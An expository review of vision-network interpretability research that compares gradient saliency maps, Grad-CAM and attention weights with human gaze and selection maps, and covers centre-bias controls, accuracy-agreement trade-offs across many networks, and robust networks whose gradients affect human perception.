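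The researchers measured performance with d′, which compares how often people chose a description when it was right with how often they chose it when it was wrong. Rates of 84 and 16 per cent give a d′ of about 2, and equal rates give 0.

They tested three kinds of mask, all from the AlexNet trained on ImageNet: smoothed guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, a class activation method that does not use gradients. For all three, people did better with the right mask than with a wrong one. When the masks were right, people did best with guided backpropagation, the method whose maps agreed most with the human maps. The choice of method mattered less when the masks were wrong.

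Because the researchers changed the mask and kept the photograph the same, they could attribute the difference in recognition to the mask. Compared with the correlation, this is stronger evidence that the marked areas contain information people can use. However, the wrong masks were unusually bad, because the researchers rotated them at random and kept only those whose correlation with the right mask was below 0.4. Photographs tend to have a similar layout, with sky at the top and objects lower down, so a right mask could have an advantage over a rotated one just by fitting this layout.

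In the second masking experiment, networks classified colour photographs masked with human maps. The researchers combined each photograph with its own human map and with those of the other 24 photographs. They then checked how far the network's original top label had fallen in its ranking of all the labels. If N is the number of labels and r is the original label's new rank, the score is

N / (r + N)

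The right human maps gave higher average scores than the wrong ones for all six measures and for the shared component. The difference tended to be larger for the human measures that had agreed best with the network maps, such as the patch ratings, and smaller for fixations. For individual photographs, the difference was statistically significant only for pictures of a lighthouse, a boat, a house, a dog and a beach.

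The score makes large drops in rank look small. With 1,000 labels, it falls only from 0.999 to 0.909 when the original label drops from first place to hundredth. So the experiment is better evidence that the right human maps help than of how much they help.

This second experiment shows that networks can use the areas people select. It did not use network maps, so its result does not depend on whether guided backpropagation is faithful, but it also cannot show that a gradient map marks the areas a network relies on when it sees the whole photograph.

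### Agreement without a decision

The methods that agreed best with people in this study were among those that did worst in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passed. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, regardless of which class is being explained. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector.

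The contrast with Grad-CAM is somewhat less clear. On one of Adebayo and colleagues' measures, which compares the visual structure of two images, Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation maps did. Even so, guided backpropagation's high agreement with people could come mostly from edges and objects in the photograph rather than from the network's decision.

An edge map could agree with human gaze once it is blurred, even though making it requires no network. In a hypothetical example, a row of seven cells runs across a lawn with a dog in the middle. An edge filter responds only at the dog's two sides, which gives (0, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 0). People look mostly at the middle of the dog, which gives (0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0). The correlation between the two is only 0.44. Averaging each cell of the edge map with its two neighbours gives (0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0) and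 raises the correlation to 0.93, because the blur turns the outline into a blob that peaks where people look.

Running the same comparison with simpler maps could rule this out. Langlois and colleagues report no results for untrained networks or edge filters, and no control for centre bias, in either the paper or its appendix. They do report results for two programs that predict human attention without neural networks. Graph-Based Visual Saliency highlights places that are unusual in contrast, brightness or pattern, while Boolean Map based Saliency highlights regions surrounded by something different. Both measure a form of conspicuity without computing class scores.

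Langlois and colleagues report that network maps can predict human selection "just as well as" these specialised programs. They present this as a success for the networks, which were not designed to predict human attention. But a program can match human selection about as well without recognising anything in the photograph, so the correlation of 0.71 is weak evidence that a network's decision resembles a person's.

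Maps from trained networks can also predict gaze without using gradients or choosing a class. *Visual Attention driven by Convolutional Features* (2018) averaged the activity of all the units at each place in a network's last convolutional layer, and reports that the resulting maps predict human fixations well. The paper's explanation is that people look towards objects, and units in this layer respond to them.

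### The case for the networks

Langlois and colleagues conclude that the same parts of an image are informative to people and to networks. One result in their favour is that architecture made a substantial difference, which it should not if the maps reflected only the photograph. ResNet maps had an average correlation of 0.54 with the shared component, while the averages for the other designs ranged from 0.25 to 0.42.

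However, a network's architecture can affect its maps before any training, because the size of its filters and the connections between its layers determine how signals travel back to the pixels. The training set explained only 1.5 per cent of the variance in agreement, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the maps reflect decisions. A network trained on Places365 classifies scenes, while one trained on ImageNet usually classifies objects, so they make different decisions about the same photograph.

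There is also reason to think that training contributes to the agreement with people. According to Nie and colleagues' theory, the number of random filters needed to redraw an image to a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of values in each filter. AlexNet's first filters cover 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 values, while VGG's cover 3 by 3 pixels, or 27 values. An untrained AlexNet would therefore need about 13 times as many filters as an untrained VGG network to redraw the photograph equally well. If agreement with people came only from redrawing the photograph through random filters, AlexNet's maps would be unlikely to agree best.

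Training could help by producing filters that respond to edges and ignore plain backgrounds, as Nie and colleagues found in trained networks. Such filters are useful for almost any set of labels, which would explain why the training set made so little difference. The maps would then depend on what the network had learned about photographs in general, and hardly at all on how it classified a particular one.

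The masking experiments do not settle this either. A blurred edge map would also reveal the dog and hide most of the lawn, so it might help people as much as the network's map did, but Langlois and colleagues did not test one. Their experiments support the claim that the marked areas are useful for recognition, but not that the maps mark them because the network used them.

### Twenty-five photographs and fitted blur

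Langlois and colleagues describe the small number of photographs as the study's main limitation. They needed more than a hundred participants per photograph to make detailed human maps. All 25 photographs came from one collection, and several showed the same kinds of thing, such as cars and houses. The results may not hold for photographs without a distinct object, such as desert scenes.

Choosing the blur to fit the human data could also have inflated the correlations. To check this, the researchers chose the amount of blur using 12 of the photographs and tested it on the other 13, repeating the process with 100 random splits. For AlexNet's best maps, the average correlation was 0.711 on the photographs used to choose the blur and 0.710 on the others, so the result is not due to overfitting or a few unusual photographs.

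Even with this check, the blur may have helped some methods more than others. Blurring can turn fine speckle into a smooth map at whatever scale best fits the human data, but it cannot add detail to a coarse Grad-CAM map. It would also help an edge map, as in the example of the dog, so the corrected figure of 0.710 does not resolve the puzzle about guided backpropagation.

### Later experiments in both directions

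The closest later test is by Müller and colleagues, who showed participants only 5 per cent of each image. They chose the visible pieces using people's gaze, people's drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI, a method that adds up integrated gradients within regions of the image. In the first experiment, 24 people saw a label such as "desert", then a piece of an image, and decided whether the two matched.

| Source of the visible piece | Errors | Average response time |
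|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 6.0% | 956 ms |
| Drawings | 7.1% | 936 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 9.5% | 968 ms |
| XRAI | 13.2% | 1,104 ms |

People could use pieces from all four sources, as they made fewer errors than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. This supports Langlois and colleagues' finding that network maps can mark areas that are useful to people. But when a 152-layer ResNet classified the same pieces, its performance resembled people's only for the pieces from Grad-CAM and XRAI, and differed for the pieces that people had selected. An area that is informative to a person may therefore be less informative to a network, even if it is more useful than an area from the wrong photograph.

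*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* reports that, for image classifiers, human attention maps were less faithful to the network than Grad-CAM maps. In Langlois and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM was one of the methods that agreed least with people. The two studies used different photographs and networks, but together they suggest that high agreement with people is a poor guide to faithfulness.

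Neither later study tested guided backpropagation against human maps, so neither is a replication of the result for AlexNet.

### A control that could decide the matter

The 2021 study's code, published as *neurips attention*, includes the photographs and the human maps, so other researchers could run the missing controls without recruiting participants. They could make smoothed guided backpropagation maps from AlexNets with random weights and blurred maps from an edge filter, choosing the blur for each as in the study. To control for centre bias, they could use the average human map of the other 24 photographs as the comparison for each photograph. They should also include plain gradient maps, which the study left out.

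If the untrained networks or the edge filter also reached a correlation of about 0.7, the original result would be evidence about photographs rather than about what networks learn. If they scored much lower, training would clearly matter. Nie and colleagues' findings about trained filters are consistent with either outcome.

Even a large effect of training would not show that the maps reflect a particular decision. A better test, based on an idea from Yona and Greenfeld, would use images with two objects, such as a terrier and a ball. One group of people would uncover the parts needed to recognise the terrier, and another the parts needed to recognise the ball. If a network's map reflects its score for a particular class, its map for "ball" should match the ball group's choices better than the terrier group's, and its map for "terrier" should do the reverse. An edge map would fail this test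 because it is the same for both classes, and guided backpropagation would probably fail too.

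## Agreement with people across networks of different accuracy and design

In the 2021 study by Langlois and colleagues, the maps that agreed best with people came from AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the five network designs. Classifiers have become much more accurate since AlexNet, but their gradient maps have moved further from human selection maps, according to a comparison of 84 networks. If the gains in accuracy had come from relying on the same parts of a photograph as people do, the maps should have moved closer.

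### Accuracy and agreement in 84 networks

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared gradient maps with ClickMe maps, which players made by painting over the most informative parts of photographs. They tested networks including 50 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, ten vision transformers and 13 networks trained to withstand noise or deliberate tampering. They used plain gradient maps because they could compute them the same way for every network, without choosing any settings.

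Each network's score is the Spearman correlation between its map and the average human map for each photograph, averaged across photographs and divided by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the network agreed with people as well as the two halves agreed with each other.

DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the highest score, 38 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8 per cent of test photographs correctly, scored 22 per cent, or a correlation of about 0.15. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The researchers found a similar trend with maps from Clicktionary, the version of the game with two human players. These maps cover only 200 photographs but are more reliable.

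Low accuracy did not guarantee high agreement. BagNet33 classified only 63 per cent of photographs correctly, and it also scored 22 per cent for agreement. Fel and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which, past a certain accuracy, the best agreement achieved by any network falls as accuracy rises.

The average ClickMe map, which is the same for every photograph and brightest in the middle, served as a control for centre bias. Only 42 of the 84 networks had gradient maps that matched what people had selected better than this average map did.

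### What could cause the decline

Fel and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming worse models of human vision. This depends on premise 2, because gradient maps can show that a network relies on different parts of a photograph than people do only if the maps mark the parts the network uses. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the gradient maps of ordinary networks were no better than chance at marking those parts. Part of the decline in agreement could therefore come from the gradients rather than from what the networks use.

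Noise is one possibility. Suppose that a gradient map is the sum of a pattern showing what the network uses and some unrelated noise. Then, at least for Pearson correlation,

measured correlation = correlation without noise × √s

where s is the share of the map's variance that comes from the pattern. If DenseNet121 and the ConvNeXt relied on exactly the same parts of every photograph, noise alone could still produce scores of 38 and 22 per cent. For this to happen, s would have to be about a third as large for the ConvNeXt, since (22/38)² is about 0.34.

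Fel and colleagues answer this objection well, because they repeated the comparison with maps 4 and 16 times coarser and the trend remained. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), repeats the result for the coarsest maps and concludes that smoothing is not enough to remove the trade-off. If each cell of a coarse map averages 16 by 16 pixels, speckle that varies independently from pixel to pixel shrinks to a sixteenth of its size, so such speckle is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

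Averaging a map to make it coarser does not correct the other faults of gradients. Saturation can darken an entire snout in the map, and the snout will stay dark after averaging. If gradients shrink for the features a network has learned best, as Sundararajan and colleagues suspected, the most accurate networks could have the smallest gradients on the features they share with people. A function added to all the class scores could also leave a broad pattern that remains after averaging.

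Fel and colleagues also found that agreement depends strongly on the type of map. The gradient maps of one vision transformer scored 28.7 per cent, a correlation of about 0.19. When they combined the transformer's attention weights across its layers, the maps had a correlation of 0.393 with the ClickMe maps. The type of network and its training were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the researchers made the maps. The method could also explain a difference in agreement between two networks' gradient maps.

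### Recognising animals from a few visible parts

Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not use networks' gradient maps. They showed 199 people, recruited online, photographs from Clicktionary, 100 of animals, such as border collies and bald eagles, and 100 of vehicles, such as school buses and speedboats. Each photograph was in greyscale and mostly hidden. The visible region started at the pixel that Clicktionary players had found most important and grew outwards until it covered between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels. The rest of the image was noise made by scrambling the photograph, which removes recognisable shapes.

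Each image appeared for 400 milliseconds, and people had 550 milliseconds from when it appeared to press a key for "animal" or "not animal" (an appendix gives the limit as 650). The short limit was meant to isolate the first rapid pass through the visual system, which ordinary networks resemble most. Each person saw only one version of each photograph.

The networks classified the same images, and the researchers counted an answer as "animal" if the most likely of the 1,000 classes was an animal. For people and for each network, they plotted how accuracy, relative to that on complete photographs, rose as more of the object became visible. They measured how closely each network's curve matched the human curve.

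Here too, more accurate networks tended to differ more from people. BagNet33 came closest to people, despite its accuracy of 63 per cent on ImageNet. An ordinary vision transformer used the visible parts less efficiently than people did. These results are the best evidence that the trend reflects a real difference in how networks recognise objects, because faulty gradients can't explain them.

These results are weaker evidence about which parts of a photograph the networks select. The researchers revealed only parts that people had chosen, so the experiment could not show whether a network would have done better with other parts. The noisy backgrounds were also unlike the networks' training images, a problem shared with deletion tests, and some networks may tolerate them better than others. BagNet33 is also an odd network to be the most human-like, because it adds up evidence from small patches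 without using their arrangement, so it could recognise a dog whose parts were in the wrong places.

The gradient maps and the recognition experiment also gave only partly similar rankings of how human-like the networks were. Excluding networks trained on human maps, the correlation between a network's ClickMe score and its recognition score was 0.51. For Clicktionary scores, the correlation was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, even though the recognition experiment used photographs from Clicktionary. If gradient maps showed which parts of a photograph each network relied on, one might have expected a closer relation for the same photographs.

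### Newer networks and recordings from monkeys

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to newer networks. They drew on a collection of several hundred networks, of which 111 matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per photograph, and another four exceeded it. They compared the networks with ClickMe maps using smoothed gradients, which should reduce speckle.

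Agreement again rose with accuracy and then fell steeply. It peaked with a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. This network's maps accounted for about half the variance in the human maps.

The type of network at the peak complicates the interpretation. Shah and colleagues found that the gradient maps of robust networks marked useful features much better than those of ordinary networks. If most of the more accurate networks were not robustly trained, their lower agreement with people could mean that their maps were less faithful, even if the networks relied on much the same features. Comparing robust networks of different accuracy would help to distinguish less faithful maps from a real difference in features.

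Linsley and colleagues also tested, without using gradient maps, how well the activity of a network's units predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Predictions improved with a network's accuracy on ImageNet up to about 70 per cent, where the best networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, and then got worse. The trend also reversed in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys fixated different places in the same image. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better than human accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network.

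These results make it more plausible that the networks really are becoming less like primate vision. But the results concern how networks represent images, not which parts of an image they select. A network could rely on the dog's snout, as people do, and still represent it in a way that does not match a monkey's neurons.

Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newest networks rely on background textures, overall image statistics and even printed labels. Fel and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in accuracy come from shortcuts that work on ImageNet, whose labels contain errors. If so, low agreement would reflect a real difference in what people and networks use. Editing the photographs could test this more directly than comparing maps. For example, if removing a watermark changed an accurate network's classification but not a less accurate network's, the accurate network would depend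 on something that people ignore.

The decline is not inevitable, since Fel and colleagues raised both accuracy and agreement by training networks to match the human maps.

### Attention inside the network

Researchers have also compared gaze with active attention, although some early studies used passive maps and called them attention mechanisms. In *Do Humans Look Where Deep Convolutional Neural Networks “Attend”?*, Ebrahimpour, Falandays and colleagues (2019) recorded the gaze of 15 students, who had five seconds to name as many objects as they could in each of 200 photographs. They compared the gaze maps with class activation maps, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a passive method of their own. Class activation maps came closest to gaze, but no method matched it particularly well.

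The measure of agreement was the average absolute difference between the network's map and the map of people's gaze, which can favour dark network maps. Suppose people's gaze gives five cells the values (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A network map of (0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2) peaks in the right place but has an average error of 0.28, while a completely dark map has an error of 0.2. The ranking of the methods may therefore depend partly on how much of the image each method's map leaves dark.

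Lai and colleagues (2021) compared human attention with active attention in networks. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that active attention in networks that process only images tends to select different regions from those people select.

Training can change a network's agreement with people even if its design stays the same. In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) compared vision transformers trained on labelled images with others trained using DINO, a self-supervised method in which a network learns without labels by making its outputs for different views of the same image match.

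The University of Osaka's *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision* describes a comparison between human gaze and six transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers. For each head (one of a layer's parallel sets of attention weights), the researchers found where the weights peaked in each video frame and compared that location with where people had looked in two collections of video clips.

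Christian and colleagues conclude that attention resembled human gaze after self-supervised training but not after training on labels. Yamamoto and colleagues describe the attention of conventionally trained transformers as dispersed and unfocused. How well a transformer matches human gaze therefore depends partly on its training, and a high match does not require learning to name objects, since DINO trains without labels. Peak positions are an incomplete measure of this match, because a head can peak where a person looks while giving almost as much weight to the rest of the frame.

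### Four captioning models

Christian and colleagues tested how design affects attention in models that caption images. In these models, an encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a decoder uses them to write a caption one word at a time. For each word, the decoder gives a weight to each of 196 places in the image. These weights are a form of active attention.

The researchers built four models by pairing each of two encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with each of two decoders, an LSTM and a Transformer. The LSTM keeps a running memory of the caption so far, while the Transformer can refer back to each earlier word separately. The researchers trained all four models on the same captions with the same settings.

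The models performed two tasks on 200 photographs, each containing at least one person. In the Describe task, they described the scene. In the Social task, they stated what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The researchers recorded the gaze of 22 people who did the Describe task and 27 others who did the Social task.

They averaged each model's weights over all the words in its caption, then calculated the Spearman correlation between this average and each person's gaze map. For the Transformer decoders, which have 32 heads, they used the head that agreed best with people, choosing it on some photographs and testing it on others. The table shows agreement as a percentage of the average correlation between two people doing the same task. It also includes two large pretrained models, Molmo and Qwen3.5, and two simple maps for comparison. The last two columns show the results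 after statistically removing the effect of centre bias.

| Source of the map | Social | Describe | Social, centre bias removed | Describe, centre bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Convolutional encoder, Transformer | 74% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Transformer encoder, Transformer | 57% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
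| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| Average gaze on other photographs | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of all people in the photograph | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

Saliency maps from both LSTM models matched human attention better than those from either Transformer model. The choice of decoder explained 43 per cent of the variance in agreement, compared with 9 per cent for the encoder. The LSTM models also did better on five other similarity measures, and blurring the maps did not change the ranking of the four models. However, the decoders differed in size and depth as well as type, so type may not fully explain the difference.

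The 89 per cent agreement is relative to a low standard, since two people's gaze maps had an average correlation of only 0.272 in the Social task and 0.248 in the Describe task. A model that reproduced the pattern people share in the Social task, without their individual noise, would have a correlation of about √0.272, or 0.52, with each person. The best model reached 0.243, less than half of that.

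Simple maps also did better than any of the four models. In the Describe task, a map of the average gaze on other photographs reached 94 per cent without using any information about the photograph being tested. In the Social task, a map that marked every person reached 98 per cent. Removing centre bias lowered all four models' scores, but the models still agreed with people to some extent, so their maps contained information about individual photographs.

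The same control gives further reason to doubt the 2021 result for AlexNet. Langlois and colleagues had reported that network maps predicted human selection about as well as specialised programs such as Graph-Based Visual Saliency. In the Princeton study, that program's maps had a correlation of 0.93 with the average gaze map, and its score fell to about 20 per cent once the researchers removed centre bias. If the program behaved similarly on the earlier photographs, a network could have matched its performance with little information about what the photographs showed.

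Larger models did not consistently agree better with people. Molmo clearly beat the four small models once centre bias was removed. It has about 7 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the best of the four. Qwen3.5 is slightly larger than Molmo but did much worse. Researchers could extract these models' attention weights because the developers have published the models. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for closed models, so some studies ask a model to predict where people will look. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (Wang and Vallejo, 2026) is one example. This method tests the model's predictions about people, not which parts of the image it uses.

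Christian and colleagues also used the maps to predict brain activity in existing scans of eight people. They expected the best predictions in parietal cortex, which is associated with directing attention, but predictions were worst there and better in areas that process visual features and objects. The encoder affected the predictions more than the decoder did, the reverse of the result for gaze. The participants had kept their eyes on the centre of each image and judged whether they had seen it before, so the poor predictions in parietal cortex might be due to the different task.

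### Whether attention shifts with the task

The most selective models did not agree best with people. Christian and colleagues estimated how many of the 196 places each map effectively covered and compared each model's maps of the same photograph in the two tasks.

| Source of the map | Places effectively covered | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18 to 26 | 0.658 |
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | About 195 | 0.745 |
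| Transformer encoder, LSTM | About 195 | 0.767 |
| Convolutional encoder, Transformer | 91 to 118 | 0.344 |
| Transformer encoder, Transformer | 121 to 148 | 0.349 |

Averaged over the words of a caption, the LSTM models' attention maps showed very little selection, giving nearly equal weight to every place, though averaging may hide sharper attention at individual words. These maps could still score well on Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of places, so having 1 per cent more weight than a neighbour counts the same as having ten times more. Christian and colleagues suggest that spread-out maps may also have an advantage because people look around a new photograph to find out what is in it, while a model receives all 196 places at once.

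The LSTM models' maps also changed less between tasks than people's gaze did, while the Transformer models' maps changed more. The difference between the LSTM models and people may be smaller than it looks, though. Different people did the two tasks, and noise in the two groups' average maps would lower the correlation between them even if the task had no effect. The share of a group's average map that is not noise is approximately

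n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of people and r is the correlation between two of them. This gives 0.91 for the 27 people in the Social task and 0.88 for the 22 in the Describe task. Dividing 0.658 by the square root of 0.91 × 0.88 gives about 0.74, almost the same as for the LSTM models. The Transformer models' correlations of about 0.35 remain far lower.

Changing the task tests selection better than measuring overlap on a single task. The photograph stays the same, so its edges, its conspicuous objects and the position of its centre can't explain why a map changes. Suppose that people's gaze gives five cells of a photograph the values (1, 2, 4, 2, 1) when they describe the scene and (1, 4, 3, 1, 1) when they work out what someone in it is attending to. A fixed map of (1, 3, 4, 1, 1) has a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the first and 0.88 with the second, so it would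 score well on either task alone even though it does not respond to the task.

The correlations between tasks in the table show how much each model's map changed, but not whether it shifted toward the places people looked at. A stricter test, which the fixed map would fail, would check whether a model's Social map matches the gaze of people doing the Social task better than that of people doing the Describe task, and whether the reverse is true of its Describe map.

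The four models' changes also came partly from further training. The researchers made the Social version of each model by training the Describe version on 3,299 new captions, so they compared two sets of learned weights. A person can switch between the tasks as soon as someone asks. A test for this kind of selection would give a single trained model both instructions and compare the same attention head under each. Molmo and Qwen3.5 would suit this test because they can follow different instructions without retraining.

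## Training that brings gradients closer to human perception

Engineers use adversarial training to make networks harder to fool. At each step, they alter the training photographs slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and train the network to label the altered versions correctly. Although this procedure uses no information about human vision, the gradients of robust networks often look like the object in the photograph, while those of ordinary networks look like speckle.

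Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Tsipras and colleagues with first noticing this effect. Other researchers then found that following a robust network's gradients step by step can turn an image into a crude picture of a chosen class. Robust networks are also the ones that passed DiffROAR and BlockMNIST, so their gradient maps mark useful features better than most.

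### Realistic and unrealistic changes

Photographs are a tiny part of all the ways to fill a grid with pixel values, almost all of which look like static. Srinivas and colleagues treat the set of photographs as a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Small changes such as turning a dog's head or dimming the light move an image along this surface to another realistic photograph, but adding speckle moves it off the surface and makes it unrealistic.

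One proof relates a network's response to unrealistic changes to the direction of its gradient, using two ratios. The first is the average squared change in the output caused by the off-manifold (unrealistic) part of some random noise, divided by the average squared change caused by all of the noise. The second is the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part, divided by the squared length of the whole gradient. The two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks, so a network ignores unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient points along the manifold.

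The proof is short for a linear function of two pixels. Suppose the pixels are neighbours and always have the same brightness in real photographs, so realistic images lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Let a be the function's slope along this line and b its slope at right angles to it. The squared length of the gradient is a² + b², and that of its off-manifold part is b², so the second ratio is b² / (a² + b²).

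Now add noise with a component u along the line and a component v across it, independent of each other, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². The output changes by au + bv. The average of (au + bv)² is a²σ² + b²σ², because the average of uv is zero. The off-manifold noise alone changes the output by bv, and the average of its square is b²σ². The first ratio is therefore

b²σ² / (a²σ² + b²σ²) = b² / (a² + b²)

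which is the same as the second. For a linear function this holds whatever the size of the noise. For a network, the noise has to be small enough for the Taylor approximation to hold.

The example also suggests why robust training has this effect. The functions 3x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ give the same output for every realistic image, so they fit the training photographs equally well. A penalty on large gradients favours the second, because its squared gradient is 8 instead of 10. The second function also has an off-manifold ratio of 0, compared with 0.2 for the first.

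Srinivas and colleagues make a similar general argument. Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction equally, but a network needs some sensitivity to realistic changes to tell the classes apart. It can lose its sensitivity to unrealistic changes without classifying any worse. They offer this as an informal argument and say that a rigorous explanation is still missing.

### Signal and distractor

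A gradient along the manifold could still highlight the lawn, since replacing grass with gravel also gives a realistic image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the remaining pixels statistically independent of the label. If dogs and cats appear against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

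Their second theorem is about the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of each label for every image. It states that this classifier's gradient is zero at the distractor. If ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels, then

∇ log p(dog | x) = ∇ log p(x | dog) − [p(dog | x) ∇ log p(x | dog) + p(cat | x) ∇ log p(x | cat)]

At a background pixel, ∇ log p(x | dog) and ∇ log p(x | cat) have the same value, d, because the background does not depend on the animal. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side is d − d = 0.

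The proof requires a stronger assumption than the definition of a distractor provides. In the earlier example of pale and dark dogs, the wall is a distractor because it is independent of the label, yet the best classifier's gradient is as large at the wall as at the coat. The theorem holds if the distractor is also unrelated to the signal within each class. This condition fails when the same lamp lights the coat and the wall.

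The theory also predicts little about image datasets with many varied classes. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the background in such datasets can be related to the label, which leaves no distractor. The best possible classifier would then have gradients over much of the image. The theorems do not cover human perception. The researchers separately hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal.

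### Three degrees of robustness

To test the theory, Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using several kinds of robust training, each at a range of strengths. To estimate which changes to a photograph were realistic, they used another network that had learned to compress and rebuild the photographs. All the kinds of training gave the same pattern.

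| Strength of robust training | Response to unrealistic changes | Response to realistic changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | Strong | High | Speckled |
| Intermediate ("Bayes-aligned") | Weak | Strong | High | Resemble the object |
| Excessive | Weak | Weak | Low | Resemble the object less |

The researchers compared the gradients with gradients of the images' log density, which they estimated with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. They measured similarity by comparing AlexNet's internal responses to pictures of the two gradients, a method that matches human judgements of similarity well. No human participants judged the gradients themselves.

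This comparison supports the view that class scores are implicit models of images better than it supports premise 1. In the main test on CIFAR-10, the diffusion model did not use class labels, and the researchers summed the network's gradients for all ten class scores. A version with separate classes gave similar results. A robust network's gradient can therefore resemble a dog because it reflects what photographs look like, whether or not it shows why the network classified the image as "dog".

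An experiment with handwritten digits tested whether networks distinguish signal from distractor. Each image contained a digit, which determined the label, and a letter A, which was the same in every image. The researchers added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

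### Changing what people report seeing

If robust networks and people are sensitive to the same features, image changes computed from a robust network's gradients should affect people too. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with 119 people recruited online. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

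The researchers measured a change to a photograph by squaring the change in each of its 150,528 pixel values, adding the squares and taking the square root. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure. The main experiments limited changes to 30, which would be about 0.08 per value if spread evenly. Random changes of this size do not stop people from recognising an object. To make a change targeted at a new category, the researchers computed the gradient of a network's loss for that category, adjusted the pixels slightly in the direction that lowered the loss, and repeated this hundreds of times or more without exceeding the limit.

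When the changes were meant only to disrupt recognition, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes were meant to produce a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had very little effect, and mixing in some of a real photograph from the target category did not work either. The targeted changes also worked on photographs from the internet (55 per cent) and on images that began as pure noise (70 per cent).

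Robust networks trained to withstand changes of up to 3 affected people more efficiently than those trained with limits of 1 or 10. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar pattern, although the two studies measured different things. The match between networks and people was incomplete, since people typically needed changes about twice as large as a comparable robust network did to show the same disruption.

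This tests shared sensitivity more directly than comparing two maps does, partly because it accounts for the signs of the slopes. Suppose a network's slopes for four pixels are (2, 2, 0, 0), and a person's template, the human counterpart of a gradient, is (2, −2, 0, 0). The two maps are identical if signs are ignored. But brightening the first two pixels by 0.1 raises the network's score by 0.4 and leaves the person's decision variable unchanged, because 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Image changes based on this network's slopes would therefore have no effect on this person.

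The experiment also measures a response that the researchers caused. Two maps can match simply because both are bright in the middle or both trace edges, but neither similarity would make people report a crab when the network's target was "crab".

However, the result does not validate the gradient map of the original photograph. The researchers recalculated the gradient after every step, so the final change depended on many gradients, most of them for already altered images. The experiment also provides little evidence about selective attention. It shows that certain changes affect what people see, but not that people gave the changed parts of the image priority over others.

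### Follow-up experiments

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used the same method to make images easier to recognise. They changed each image to raise a robust network's score for the correct class, then showed the changed images to 62 people for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy at naming 16 kinds of animal rose from 75 to as much as 84 per cent. Three standard ways of enhancing photographs, which adjust features such as contrast, made no significant difference even though they changed the pixels more.

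They also used the method to teach people unfamiliar categories. Novices practised on enhanced images of moths or skin lesions, with the enhancement gradually fading, and then took a test on unaltered images. They identified 58 per cent of the moths and 45 per cent of the lesions, compared with 47 and 38 per cent for people who had practised on ordinary images. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The enhancement must therefore have emphasised features that people can learn to use in ordinary images.

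More recent work has also found limits to this match. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) created 1,008 images using four robust networks. For each image, two of the networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

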